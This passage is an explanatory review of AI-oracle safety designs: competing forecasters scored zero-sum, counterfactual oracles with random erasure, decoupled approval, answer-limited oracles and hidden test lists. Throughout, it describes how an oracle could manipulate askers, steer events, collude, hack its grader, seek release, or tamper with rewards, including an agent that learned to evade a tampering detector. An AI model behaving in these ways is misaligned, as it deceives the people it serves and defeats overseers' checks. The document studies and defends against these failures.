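In practice, the asker may struggle to compare the forecasts. The restaurant owner cares about a single yes-or-no outcome, but a government choosing a policy would face forecasts covering a vast number of them. In a discussion below *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, its author says that even ten or so possible outcomes start to cause problems, and suggests having AIs debate how to group them.

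### A toy experiment

Hudson tested the scheme on small simulated decisions, each with eight possible actions, eight possible outcomes and eight numbers describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities. A simulated asker with random preferences was more likely to choose actions that looked better.

Hudson then trained models to predict the outcomes and deliberately gave them the means to manipulate, by adjusting each model according to how its forecasts affected the asker's choice as well as how accurate they were. Hudson scored each model in one group on its own accuracy and used zero-sum scoring for the others. Some of those competed against a frozen copy that made identical forecasts. For the rest, Hudson randomly switched off parts of the network to get two slightly different forecasts from the same model, and scored these against each other.

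The models trained on their own accuracy became the most accurate about the actions the asker took, because they led the asker towards predictable ones. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, at about the point when the asker's results stopped improving. With either kind of zero-sum scoring, both measures of accuracy rose and the asker's results kept improving. A developer who checked forecasts only against the outcomes of the actions taken would have preferred the manipulative models.

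In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate and tried to train this out of them. Competition against an identical copy worked about as well as removing from training the forecast's effect on the asker's choice. Competition between two slightly different forecasts worked faster and gave the asker better results. Its advantage over removing the effect was statistically significant, but its advantage over the identical copy was not. Hudson suggests that when forecasts differ slightly, the more accurate one gains if the asker takes an action that both had been understating.

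The result for identical copies is expected, because their scores are always equal. Changing the asker's choice can't produce a gain, so training has nothing to reinforce. The other version is more informative, because its two forecasts differ and the cancellation is only approximate. Changing the scoring rule, the number of competing forecasts or the way the asker combined them made no major difference. But these models learned to manipulate because the training procedure calculated how to do it for them. *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules* presents the theory as the main result and says that experiments with larger models are unlikely to reveal much about systems that pursue goals of their own.

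### Does competition stop question shaping?

Hudson designed the scheme for choices between actions, but the same cancellation applies to later questions. In the restaurant, exaggerating the chance of a fish delivery from 70% to 90% worsened the oracle's score by 0.04, and an easier next question improved it by 0.2025. With an equally informed and honest rival, the exaggeration still worsens the oracle's score by 0.04, but the easier question gains it nothing because it improves the rival's score equally. An extra question is also worth zero to both, so an answerer that adds up its scores gains nothing by keeping the owner talking or by driving her away.

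Now suppose the rival knows nothing and always reports 50%. An honest, well-informed answerer's expected score is

(0.5 − q)² = 0.25 − q(1 − q)

This equals its own Brier performance plus a constant, so the full incentive returns. The question about Saturday's party, which is 95% likely to turn up, is again worth 0.2025 more than the question about the second supplier.

Most rivals would know something, so the better-informed answerer prefers the questions on which its rival is most mistaken, whether or not they are easy. A question about whether the party will turn up is worth nothing if both know that it probably will. But if one knows that the chef has an 80% chance of resigning and the other says 50%, a question about the chef is worth 0.09 to the better-informed one. It may even gain from making events less predictable, if they become harder to predict for its rival than for itself.

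Sempere and Lawsen found this pattern in the relative Brier scores that some forecasting sites use, where the rival is the crowd. They proved that a forecaster who wants a good average should answer a question only if she expects to beat the crowd on it by more than her current average margin. An oracle that can't skip questions could instead give answers that lead the asker to a subject its rival doesn't understand.

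An answerer scored against others can also gain by lying to change which action the asker takes. Chen and colleagues describe a manager who wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. Experts make forecasts one after another, and each is rewarded for improving on the previous forecast. The current forecasts are 60% for developer A and 80% for developer B. An expert who believes the true figures are 70% and 80% earns nothing if the manager hires B, because she thinks B's forecast is already right. But if she raises A's forecast to 70% and lowers B's below that, the manager hires A, and she is rewarded for correcting A's forecast.

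How much this matters depends on how unequal the answerers are. If a well-informed answerer has a rival that is 5 percentage points off on one question and 10 points off on another, it gains 0.0075 by moving the asker from the first question to the second. That is about a twenty-seventh of the gain without competition, so an exaggeration that lowers its score by 0.04 would never be worthwhile. *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules* similarly argues that for capable models with similar beliefs, working out where they have an advantage may not be worth the effort. The paper presents this as a stopgap that probably won't hold for very powerful systems.

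Private information also complicates honest reporting. Suppose an answerer thinks the second supplier is unreliable. If the owner orders from that supplier anyway, the answerer's rival must have given a favourable forecast, perhaps because it knew something the answerer didn't. The answerer therefore scores best by reporting what it would believe if it learned that the owner had chosen that supplier. *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules* conjectures that some scoring scheme could make repeated public forecasts converge on everyone's combined information. But an answerer might mislead its rivals early and gain from their mistakes later.

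Relative scores reward this kind of deception because an answerer gains as much from a rival's error as from its own accuracy. Sempere and Lawsen suspect that this is why most forecasts on Good Judgment Open come with no explanation. They also note that a forecaster could create puppet accounts and use them to make terrible forecasts, so as to look better by comparison. A developer can prevent some of this by collecting all the answers before any answerer sees another's, but then the answerers can't correct one another.

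### Competing over a published forecast

Sometimes an asker can't list the possible reactions, as when thousands of depositors read a forecast of a bank run. *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules* considers how zero-sum scoring affects such a forecast. One answerer publishes its prediction. The others see it before making their own predictions, which stay secret until the outcome is known.

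In the bank example, a single oracle did best by announcing that a run was certain, which made the true chance 94.6%. A rival that sees this announcement can now report 94.6% and win. If the published forecast is r, the resulting probability is f(r) and the rival reports it exactly, the first answerer's expected score is

−(r − f(r))²

This is never above zero, and it reaches zero only if r is a fixed point. The newspaper therefore publishes an accurate forecast, which no strictly proper rule for a single answerer can guarantee.

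However, the forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% all score zero, so the scores don't determine whether the bank probably survives. The author calls this very much a second-best solution.

The order of reporting also matters. If both AIs commit to a forecast and the newspaper then picks one at random to publish, none of the three fixed points is stable. Suppose both plan to say 10% and one switches to 80%. If the newspaper publishes the 80% forecast, the true chance becomes 82.1% and the AI that switched wins by 0.52. If it publishes the 10% forecast, that AI loses by 0.49, so switching gains it about 0.015 on average.

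### Collusion and identical copies

Because the scores add up to zero, two answerers can't both score higher than they would by being honest. If they agree to understate a good supplier, they get nothing for it, and each could gain by breaking the agreement. This differs from the case of two criminals who can each get a lighter sentence if both keep quiet. Repeating the game doesn't help the answerers, since neither can offer the other a later gain without taking an equal loss.

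Answerers can even correct errors by cooperating. Suppose ten answerers all put the first supplier's chance of delivering at 1% and the second's at 25%, and the owner averages their forecasts instead of believing the most favourable one. A single answerer can't change her choice, because even if it reports 100% for the first supplier and 0% for the second, the averages are about 11% and 22.5%. But nine of them together could report the true 50% for the first supplier and get it chosen, which would raise their scores and lower the tenth's. Hudson proves that averaging works for any number of answerers if groups can change their reports together, provided the asker's preferences meet a standard consistency condition. With only two answerers, averaging works without such cooperation.

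These arguments assume that the answerers care only about their zero-sum scores. If they share some other goal, they can tell matching lies without lowering their scores, because both still score zero. An ordinary accuracy score would at least penalise an exaggerated forecast that the grader can check. A developer could create a shared goal by accident if she trained several pairs and kept the one with the best absolute accuracy, because this would favour pairs that led askers towards predictable actions.

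Using identical copies of one model makes the answerers equally informed but worsens this problem. Two copies that reason alike will give the same answer, so the difference between their scores will be zero whatever the answer is. A copy that takes this into account has no incentive to be honest. *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules* therefore assumes that each copy follows causal decision theory, which judges an action only by what it causes. Such a copy treats the other copy's answer as fixed and does best by reporting honestly. Ensuring that a model reasons this way, and continues to, is an open problem.

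Training provides some protection. In the toy experiment, each update changed one forecast while holding the other fixed, so it rewarded honesty whatever decision theory the model followed. This protection could fail if a model learns to reason about its copies elsewhere, or starts doing so once it is in use.

A developer who keeps only the highest-scoring answerer is running a competition with a single prize, which can reward dishonest answers even when the answerers don't collude. Witkowski and colleagues give the example of two forecasters who put an event's probability at 80% and 90%. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks is 20% likely. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if it does happen, which she thinks is 80% likely. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results described modelling his competitors' entries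 and choosing the forecast most likely to finish in the top five.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no competition with a single prize can make honesty strictly best unless it picks the winner partly by chance. With two forecasters, each one's probability of winning could be one half plus half the difference between her score and the other's. The forecaster who believes the event is 80% likely then expects a 50.5% chance of winning if she reports honestly and about 49.4% if she reports 95%. Under this rule, a single event does little to distinguish good forecasters from bad ones. They solve this by running a separate lottery for each of many independent events and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries.

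### A grader whom both rivals can sway

The cancellation depends on rivals giving the same forecast. Multiplying out the squares in the two-answerer formula gives

r₂² − r₁² + 2q(r₁ − r₂)

Each answerer's stake in the outcome is proportional to how much the reports differ, so it is zero when they are equal. A reader of *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules* pointed out that a predictor might bribe one candidate to drop out and then bet on another. The author replied that predictive models can, by default, only make predictions. That is less reassuring when a person's judgement settles the question, because the predictors can influence that person with what they write.

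Suppose the museum consults two oracles about its unsigned picture, and q is now the probability that the curator decides the artist painted it. If one oracle reports 95% and the other 5%, each percentage point added to q raises the first oracle's expected score by 0.018 and lowers the second's by the same amount, so each will argue as persuasively as it can for its own answer. This is the debate described earlier, and it helps if the curator can tell when one oracle exposes the other's invented evidence. If he is impressed by technical analysis that he can't check, both will supply it, because either would lose by stopping, even though neither gains an advantage.

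The oracles may also both predict that the curator will decide wrongly. Suppose both know that the artist painted the picture and that the curator has only a 30% chance of accepting this. If both report 30%, both score zero. If one reports 100% instead, its expected score is −0.49, and this becomes positive only if its arguments raise the curator's chance of agreeing above 65%.

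## Separating the people who read answers from the process that grades them

The museum's curator and the bank's depositors both help settle a question after reading the oracle's answer. A developer could prevent this by scoring only answers that nobody has read, but people consult an oracle because they want to read its answers.

Armstrong and O'Rourke avoid this by waiting until the oracle has answered, then choosing at random whether to show people the answer or grade it. They call the design a counterfactual oracle. The oracle gets the best grade by predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer, even though somebody usually does.

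### How erasure works

Suppose an investor asks what profit a company will make next year.

1. The oracle gives a number, and the system locks it away.
2. A random draw, which the oracle can't predict, decides what happens to the answer.
3. Usually, say 99 times in a hundred, the system gives the oracle a reward of zero and switches it off. Only then does the investor read the answer.
4. Otherwise there is an erasure, and no human ever reads the answer. A program waits for the company to report its profit, compares the two numbers and rewards the oracle using a proper scoring rule.

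Let ε be the probability of an erasure and o the oracle's answer. Among the erased cases, let m be the average profit and v its variance. If the penalty is the squared error, the oracle's expected penalty is

ε × [v + (o − m)²]

since the other cases contribute nothing. The bracket contains a difficulty term and an inaccuracy term, like the expected Brier loss. In the bank example, the oracle could lower the difficulty term because its forecast changed the chance of a run. Here, m and v describe only cases in which nobody read the answer, so the answer can't change them. The oracle can reduce only (o − m)², and it does best by answering m, the average profit when nobody reads the answer. The value of ε has no effect on which answer is best.

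The oracle gains nothing by giving an alarming answer, or one that would persuade the investor to release the oracle, because any answer that people read scores zero. Everitt and colleagues draw this as a diagram with two copies of the world. The answer affects readers in one copy, while the score depends only on the other, which has no readers. The control incentive disappears because no path runs from the answer through the readers to the score.

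The design is well suited to warnings. The health ministry's oracle did best by reporting just under 60%, but a counterfactual oracle would report 80%, the chance of an outbreak if the ministry hears nothing, and the ministry would vaccinate. Holtman (2021) points out in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating predictions, which lead them to prevent what was predicted. But the ministry gets no warning in the one case in a hundred where the system erases the answer.

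### Predicting the profits of 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on 26 fictional companies. If nobody read the forecast, the first company made a profit of 25, the second made 24, and so on down to zero. If people did read it, investors and customers reacted, and each company made 70% of its usual profit plus 60% of the profit the oracle had predicted. The oracle was a very small neural network that learned only from erasures, when nobody read its forecast.

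For the company that makes 6 when nobody reads the forecast, there are three different numbers that someone might call the right answer:

| Forecast | Does anyone read it? | Resulting profit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | No | 6 |
| 6 | Yes | 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8 |
| 10.5 | Yes | 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5 |

The counterfactual oracle learns to answer 6. When people read that answer, the company's profit is 7.8, so the forecast is too low. Answering 7.8 instead wouldn't fix this, because the profit would then rise to 8.88. The only forecast that stays accurate after people read it is the fixed point, 10.5. An oracle that aimed for accuracy on published forecasts would answer 10.5.

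The network's error on erased forecasts fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not. The design should produce this result, because a perfect counterfactual forecast in this experiment, once published, is always too low by 30% of the usual profit. The experiment shows what the oracle learns to predict, but it is not evidence that erasure restrains a system capable of manipulating people, because this network only matched each company with a number.

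The most useful answer depends on who is asking. A manager who wants to know how the company would do without the publicity needs the 6. But if the effect were reversed and forecasts lowered profits, an investor about to buy shares along with everyone else would lose money by relying on that forecast. She could correct it if she knew how other people would react, but she often can't work that out.

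### Asking again

An investor who gets a blank screen will probably want to ask again. Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid asking again, even with a different oracle. Suppose she asks a second oracle, which predicts 6, and everyone reads that answer. The company makes 7.8, and the program grades the first oracle's hidden answer against 7.8. The first oracle then scores best by predicting how the second oracle's answer will affect the result.

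If both answers come from the same model, the error reinforces itself. The next table shows what the model would eventually learn to output about this company, assuming people always read the second answer.

| Share of erasures after which someone asks again | Answer the model learns |
|---|---|
| None | 6.0 |
| 10% | 6.2 |
| 50% | 7.3 |
| All | 10.5 |

A few lapses do little harm, but regular ones bring back the self-confirming prediction that the design was supposed to prevent. Rubi and Johannes think people probably would ask again, perhaps in different words. People would be most tempted when the question was important. They could also let information through by accident, since a published forecast of the company's share price reveals much of the information in a hidden forecast of its profit. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow the oracle to answer several questions under one erasure, which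 helps if the developer groups related questions.

A reader of *Oracle paper*, Armstrong's forum post about the design, suggested having the oracle assume that people would ignore all its future answers too, so that asking again would do no harm. The reply was that all the oracle's answers would then describe a world in which the asker had tried n times and lost every answer. That world has a probability of only εⁿ, and the asker would probably be behaving very strangely by then.

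Even a single blank screen may change what people do. A ministry that has relied on an oracle for years might vaccinate as a precaution when no forecast appears. The oracle would then predict the outcome with that precaution, which would differ from the outcome in a country that had never had an oracle.

### Other oracles

An investor can follow the rules and still get a self-confirming prediction if someone else has an oracle. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask a counterfactual oracle about the price of semiconductors. When OpenAI's system erases an answer, people can still read DeepMind's, and vice versa. Each oracle therefore learns to predict the market's reaction to the other's answers.

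In the company example, if people react to one oracle's forecast b whenever they can't read the other's, the other does best by answering

a = 4.2 + 0.6b

and the same formula with a and b exchanged gives the first oracle's best answer. Both equations hold only when a and b are 10.5. Two oracles that start at 6 would move to 7.8, then 8.88, and continue towards 10.5, although neither one gains by influencing its own readers.

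The forum post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* restates the design in machine-learning terms. A reader noted that developers could avoid this problem by sharing their random numbers, so that all their systems erased the same forecasts at once. That requires competitors to cooperate and recognise when they are asking the same question.

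Rubi and Johannes consider having the oracle predict a world without any oracles. If oracles were still possible there, people would want to build one, and the original oracle would have to predict what the new oracle said. If oracles were impossible, the world might differ too much from ours to be useful for some questions. Developers also can't train an oracle on such a world, because they can't make oracles impossible at random and then see what happens. A reader proposed a world in which oracles exist but nobody can ever read their predictions. That world would be closer to ours, and people in it would have no reason to build another oracle.

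They also suggest replacing the oracle with a simple program that gives fixed answers. If the program always forecast a profit of 5, the oracle would learn to predict 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 5 = 7.2 for the company. This prediction isn't self-confirming, and it describes a world where people have some forecast to read. But developers would need to write the simple program themselves, because an oracle that controlled it could influence the result.

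### Few grades, and questions without an answer key

A counterfactual oracle learns slowly because it is graded only on erased answers, and most of its answers go to readers. With an erasure rate of 1%, it would have to answer about 700,000 questions to get as many grades as Turtel and colleagues' forecaster got in training. A rate of 10% would reduce this to about 70,000, but the asker would lose one answer in ten.

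A developer could train the oracle on past events first and use erasures only to keep it up to date. The forum post on training episodes quotes Christiano on why random grading is valuable even then. The system chooses which answers to grade only after the oracle has given them, and the oracle can't predict the choice, so the graded answers don't differ systematically from the ones people rely on. An oracle that performs well on the graded answers should therefore perform equally well on the rest. A fixed set of test questions doesn't provide this assurance, because the oracle may be able to tell that it is being tested. The assurance from random grading is weaker when the world changes suddenly, because the oracle may perform badly until enough erasures have occurred for it to adapt.

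Automatic grading also limits what people can ask. Suppose a doctor asks whether a new treatment will work and intends to use it only if the oracle says yes. If the answer is erased, she won't use the treatment, so there will be no result to grade. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require someone to test the treatment whenever the answer is erased. A program can then grade the answer, but someone has to receive an experimental treatment without the oracle's advice. Other questions, such as the museum's question about its painting, have no outcome for a program to look up.

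### Can the oracle influence the grading program?

During an erasure, the oracle's answer still reaches the program that grades it. The oracle can't manipulate a program that only subtracts one number from another. But if the developer uses a language model to judge a long answer, the oracle can exploit that model's errors. Erasure therefore removes the incentive to influence a grader only when the grading is too simple to manipulate.

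Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in the comments on the training post that we can't assume that even a simple program is secure, because it runs on a physical computer that a sufficiently capable system might find a way to affect. He argued that relying on a program that is hard to hack has the same weakness as relying on a well-built box to contain the AI, because the system inside may still be looking for a way out.

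The post's author answered that storing the oracle's output in memory and comparing it with an independently produced result should be much safer than letting people read the output first. Another commenter added that gradient descent wouldn't train the oracle to attack the program. If an attack gave the oracle a perfect score, training would stop changing it, so whether the oracle attempts an attack would depend on what kind of system training had already produced.

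The author then changed their mind about how fully this solves the problem. Even an oracle that wanted its answer to match the outcome, and not just a good score from the program, might alter the recorded outcome if it found a way to do so without anyone reading its answer. The developer needs an oracle that acts as though it cannot influence the outcome, and the author doubted that training would easily produce one.

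These objections matter most for a very capable system with some way to affect the computer that runs it. An ordinary forecaster that can only output a number is less worrying, and its problems are more likely to come from repeated questions and other oracles.

### Erasing answers only in a model of the world

In Holtman's version, the investor always gets a forecast. The oracle learns a model of the world from experience, then makes a copy of the model in which people always see a blank screen. It works out which answer would be the best prediction in that imaginary world and displays it in the real one. The oracle gains nothing in its planning by changing how the investor reacts, because nobody in the imaginary world reads the forecast.

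The oracle has to predict how people would react to a blank screen, which is difficult because it has never seen them do so. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's design, the oracle learns this from real erasures. Holtman suggests learning instead from times when people received an answer to an unrelated question. If the investor asked only about a shipping company last month, the oracle can use that month to estimate how a software company does when nobody has a forecast for it.

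This works only if the unrelated answer reveals nothing about the current question. People also can't check the forecast directly, because the world with the blank screen never happens. Rubi and Johannes warn that when nobody can verify an imagined world, training may favour a version that is easy to predict over an accurate one. The forecasts also become harder to interpret if people in Holtman's imagined world routinely consult a second oracle when they see a blank screen.

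### An oracle that cares about later questions

Erasure does not stop an oracle from influencing the questions it is asked if the oracle takes its later scores into account. The restaurant owner still reads most of the answers, and they influence what she asks next. Rubi and Johannes make this point about counterfactual oracles in general. With the earlier numbers, erasure changes the calculation very little.

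Exaggerating the chance of a fish delivery from 70% to 90% adds 0.04 to the expected penalty, but now only if the system erases and grades that answer. The expected cost is therefore 0.04ε. If the owner reads the answer instead, the exaggeration raises the chance of an easier question by δ. The easier question saves 0.2025, but only if the system grades the answer to it. The exaggeration pays when

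(1 − ε) × 0.2025δ × ε > 0.04ε

The factor ε cancels, so with an erasure rate of 1%, the exaggeration has to raise the chance of the easier question by about 20 percentage points, the same as without erasure. Making erasures rarer doesn't help, because it reduces what the AI loses by lying and what it gains later in the same proportion.

An oracle that adds up its scores could also use a later answer to make an erased forecast come true. If it had forecast that a bank would fail, it could give a frightening answer to the next question about banks, and the grading program would record only that the bank had failed.

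A reader of *Oracle paper* described a cruder version, in which the oracle answers every question with the message most likely to get it released. The system would erase a few of these messages, but the asker would eventually read one. The reply was that the design assumes a reward that covers only one question and ends before she reads the answer. When the reader asked whether this just assumed that the AI would cooperate, the answer was that developers define the reward, so they can limit it to a single question.

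The experiments with population-based training showed that defining the reward that way doesn't determine what training will produce. A commenter on the training post gave the simpler example of a program that leaves the model unchanged after each success and randomises it completely after each failure. If the program runs long enough, it will end up with a model that succeeds every time, and that model may do so by arranging easy questions for itself. Gradient descent lacks this particular bias, because it adjusts the model in whatever direction would have improved the answer just graded.

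### Deciding the correct answer first

The museum can't use an automatic record, but it can have the curator write down his verdict before he reads anything from the oracle. A program then compares his verdict with the oracle's answer. The post on training episodes treats this independence as an essential part of the counterfactual oracle. People may study the question as closely as they like when producing the correct answer, as long as the oracle's output doesn't influence them. Ordinary training on past events already has this property.

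The oracle can no longer raise its score by persuading the curator, but it still scores best by predicting his answers, including his mistakes. It also can't mislead him or teach him anything. The method works well for questions that people can answer reliably but slowly, such as whether a long contract contains a certain clause. The museum can check a few answers by hand and use the oracle for the rest.

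Nobody can record the outcome of a future event, such as next year's profit, in advance. For such events, a developer can get the same independence only by hiding the forecast until the outcome is known, as an erasure does.

### Grading one answer and using another

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes another way to separate acting from grading. At each step, the AI draws two actions independently from the same probabilities. It carries out one and asks a supervisor to rate the other. Training then makes the rated action more or less likely according to its rating.

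A small example shows why this helps. Suppose the AI can either work, which the supervisor rates 1, or tamper with the display, which the supervisor rates 0. Tampering adds 10 to the displayed rating. Under ordinary training, the AI gets 1 for working and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. Now suppose the AI draws the action it takes separately from the action the supervisor rates, and tampers half the time. The displayed rating averages 1 + 5 = 6 when the supervisor rates working, and 0 + 5 = 5 when the supervisor rates tampering. Tampering raises both averages by 5, so working still scores 1 higher and the AI learns to work.

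Uesato and colleagues prove that this holds whenever tampering adds the same amount to every rating. If an action k has an honest rating of d(k), the display shows d(k) + c, where c depends only on the action that the AI carried out. Because the AI drew k independently of that action, c does not affect, on average, which action becomes more likely.

The method was tested in a simulated three-dimensional room where an AI collected apples. The room contained pairs of blocks, and the distance between the blocks in a pair represented the rating, so the AI could change its rating by pushing or throwing a block. The table gives the main results for the best version of each method.

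| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average task score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Supervisor rates the action that the AI carried out | 18% | 13.4 |
| Supervisor rates a separate action | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary learning with a reward the AI can't change | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row shows that 6% is about how often the AI tampered by accident, when it bumped into blocks while collecting apples. Rating each action separately produced most of the improvement, because the AI then gained nothing by setting up a later opportunity to tamper. Rating a different action removed most of the remaining tampering. With Q-learning, another learning method, rating a different action reduced tampering from 26% to 12% of episodes.

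The tampering detector worked almost perfectly on an AI that had trained without it. But an AI that trained with it learned to move each block a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. A developer who saw no alarms might have concluded that the AI had stopped tampering.

The supervisor in these experiments was a program trained on the true rewards, so its ratings were much better than a person's would be. A person would also have to judge actions that the AI never carried out, which is harder than judging visible results. *REALab* (2020), which describes the simulated environment, acknowledges that the blocks are less involved in the task than people are in real life, which makes tampering less likely. Each result was an average of only two training runs. The experiments support the argument as it applies to game-playing systems, but Uesato and colleagues didn't test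 any system that talks to people.

To apply the method to an oracle, a newspaper could have its AI write two forecasts, publish one and grade the other. If the published forecast is r, the chance of a run on the bank is f(r), and the hidden forecast scores best if it equals f(r). Over many rounds, the forecasts would move towards 10% or 90%, as they did when the newspaper retrained its AI on past results. The newspaper would no longer reward its AI for announcing that a run is certain, but the forecasts would still become self-confirming. Erasure also prevents this, because nobody reads any forecast in the graded cases.

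The proof's assumption also fails here, because publishing an alarming forecast raises the scores of hidden alarming forecasts and lowers those of hidden reassuring ones, instead of changing every score by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues call an action "self-aggrandizing" when it raises its own rating in particular, and they think their method may still work if such actions are rare. A curator who marks the hidden answer has to read it, so an answer that flatters him raises its own grade. The method would help if the published answer only put him in a generous mood, since he would then mark all hidden answers more kindly.

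### Allowing only a few answers

A developer who wants to read every answer can limit what the oracle can say. Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, chooses from a prepared list of answers. In the strictest version, it can say only yes or no. Because the oracle can't write arguments, it can't use them to persuade a curator, and a yes or no is unlikely to convince anyone to release it.

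The list of allowed answers has to be short enough to contain no dangerous message, but many useful questions have more possible answers than that. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine that messages of up to five bits, or 32 possibilities, are certainly safe, and that a question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes ten bits. Two oracles could supply five bits each. This is safe if the developer can check and reward the first half before asking for the second. Otherwise each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message, and both can gain when someone reads the whole message.

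The design does not prevent event steering, because people read the answer before the outcome is known. Suppose an oracle has to name which of 26 companies will make the most profit, and being named raises a company's profit by 30%. The top company normally makes 25. Six companies, including that one, normally make at least 20, and any of them would make at least 26 if named. The oracle therefore has six correct answers to choose from, and its one-word answer can decide which company makes the most profit.

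Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking only questions for which the best answer is the same whether or not anyone hears it. For example, if being named raised a company's profits by 3%, naming the top company would be the only correct answer, because naming the runner-up would raise its profits to 24.7, still below the top company's. A developer has to know how strongly people react to an answer to be sure that a question is of this kind.

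A short list of options does allow subjective grading. To choose a research project, a funder could pay for the oracle's choice and another picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice did. She can judge success by whatever standard she likes. But unless someone hides from her which project the oracle recommended, she may judge that project more kindly.

### Letting someone else choose the questions

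An independent panel could write next month's questions in advance, or a program could draw them from news sites, as Han and colleagues' program does. The oracle then can't make the questions easier, but the asker can't follow up on what she has learned. A restaurant owner who hears that the fish probably won't arrive needs to ask about another supplier, even if that question isn't on the list.

She could keep asking her own questions and use the panel's questions only for grading. The oracle might then learn to recognise the panel's style and answer those questions more carefully. Grading a random selection of her own questions avoids this, but it lets the oracle influence the pool they are drawn from.

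Another problem with a known list is that developers can train for it. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, analyse this as a game between a company that wants its AI model to score well and an evaluator who knows only some of the tasks that matter to society. They prove that no fixed, published choice of tasks can guarantee the best result for society, since the company gains nothing by improving on tasks outside the list.

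The proposed remedy is to keep the list private and draw tasks from it at random. A company that doesn't know which tasks will be drawn does best by preparing for everything it thinks the evaluator might ask. How well this works depends on what the company expects. If it expects only questions about weather and sport, it will prepare only for those.

The secret also leaks as the company sees more tests. If the evaluator uses k tasks in each round and there are N possible tasks, Truong and colleagues' limit on society's loss after t rounds is

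4B × kt/(kt + N)

where B is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on a task. Since the loss can never exceed B anyway, the limit stops guaranteeing anything once kt reaches a third of N. With 1,000 possible tasks and ten in each weekly test, that happens after about 33 weeks. Using fewer tasks per test slows the leak but makes each score noisier. The evaluator therefore has to keep finding new kinds of task.

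The analysis concerns companies that choose how to train their models, but training on a fixed list can unintentionally have the same effect on an oracle. An oracle that trains on the panel's favourite subjects may score very well and still know little about other subjects, such as fish suppliers.

The table compares the separations, assuming that each one works as designed.

| Separation | Question shaping | Grader influence | Event steering |
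|---|---|---|---|
| Random erasure with automatic grading | Still pays if the oracle counts later scores | Prevented if the program only compares the answer with a record | Prevented for a per-question oracle, unless people ask again or read other oracles |
| Erasure only in a model of the world | Still pays if the oracle counts later scores | Prevented if the measure of accuracy is fixed and simple | Prevented if the model predicts correctly what happens without an answer |
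| Correct answer decided first | Still pays if the oracle counts later scores | Prevented, but the oracle learns to copy the grader's mistakes | Prevented for that question |
| Publishing one answer and grading another | Prevented if each grade affects only the answer it belongs to | Prevented only when influence raises all grades equally | Self-confirming predictions remain |
| Short list of allowed answers | Harder, but an answer can still change the next question | Much harder, since the oracle can't add an argument | Still pays |
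| Third party chooses the questions | Prevented if the third party doesn't react to the answers | Still pays | Still pays |
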